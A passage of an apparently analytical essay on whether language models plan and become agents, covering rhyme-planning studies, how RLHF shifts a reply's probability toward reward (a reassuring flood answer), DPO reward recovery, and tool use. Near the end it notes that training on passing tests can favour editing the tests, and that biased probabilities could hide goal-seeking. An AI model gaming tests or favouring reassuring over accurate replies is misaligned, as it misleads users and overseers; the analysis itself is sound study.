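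Planning in this sense seems to depend on both the task and the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's early computation held information mainly about the next few tokens in one task, but about much later tokens in a task where it helps to work backwards from the end. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the features for a rhyme and found that the words before the rhyme changed more than random sampling would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

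Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that information about a later word can be present in a model without guiding what it writes, which is a reason for caution. In three families of models, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal numbers at the end of the first line, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing those numbers showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them for its rhyme. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. This result is in some tension with the evidence from 23 models, though the methods differ. Adding a strong signal can show that a model would respond to a plan, whereas replacing its own signal tests whether it was relying on one.

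Even the clearest of these cases doesn't show a model influencing the world. When a poet has written "like a starving rabbit", a model that guesses "rabbit" early will predict "starving" better, so it doesn't need to sacrifice anything at "starving" to gain something later. Pre-caching does involve a small sacrifice, but the model gives up only computing capacity, and it does so to better predict a later word that is already in the document. The stored numbers affect later losses only through the model's own later computation, not through people or events outside it.

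A base model has some of the abilities an agent would need. It can represent a distant result and choose intermediate steps that lead to it. When it generates text, those steps also affect its later input. But its training favoured steps for matching what a writer did, not for changing an outcome.

### What further training changes

One common method of further training supplies part of what is missing. People compare pairs of replies, developers train a reward model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward $R$. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to the earlier model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy gives each reply $y$ a probability proportional to

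$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose someone asks whether the river will flood, and the earlier model gives a probability of 0.3 to a reassuring reply and 0.7 to a cautious one. If the reassuring reply gets a reward of 1, the cautious one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24. The evidence about the river hasn't changed, but the probabilities now reflect the reward for each reply. As a prediction of how such conversations usually continue, 0.76 is much worse than 0.3.

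Here the recovered reward is informative because the observer can compare two models. The assistant is 2.53 times as likely as the earlier model to give the reassuring reply and 0.34 times as likely to give the cautious one. The difference between the logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by 0.5, is 1, which is exactly the difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive this relation for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on the pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The observer can use it to infer what the further training favoured, provided that the training reached its optimum. Whether the assistant pursues that reward is a separate question, as it was for the forecaster and its accuracy.

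Further training also weakens porby's argument, which assumed unbiased predictions. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that further training made the probabilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023, less reliable on a test of general knowledge. The post adds that this doesn't confirm that the model seeks goals. But if an assistant's probabilities are already biased, a bias that serves some later goal is harder to notice.

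On Butlin's view, whether an assistant is an agent may depend on what we count as one output. If a whole reply is a single choice with a single reward, the assistant resembles the bandit systems that he generally does not count as agents. If each token is a choice, earlier tokens affect later inputs, and training can favour them for what they lead to. Rafailov and colleagues note that the usual training method mixes the two descriptions, because it gives one reward for the whole reply but trains the model token by token.

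That uncertainty matters much less when a model uses tools. When a current assistant works as a programmer, it writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result becomes part of the assistant's next input. If developers reward the assistant when a set of tests passes at the end, training can favour any earlier step that helped, whether fixing the program or editing the tests. The assistant's commands can affect an outcome that isn't yet settled, so they are actions in an ordinary sense, without any need to reinterpret predictions as actions.

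Tools can also turn a character's plan into events without reinforcement learning. If developers connected a base model to an email account, the letter from the mayor could reach a real council, even if the network had no goals of its own. Reinforcement learning on the results would also favor changes that make the network better at getting the money. The reassuring arguments about pure predictors assumed that the training documents had already fixed the outcomes and that the score gave no credit for changing them. Neither assumption holds for an assistant trained on the results of its own commands, even if both held for the base model it began as.
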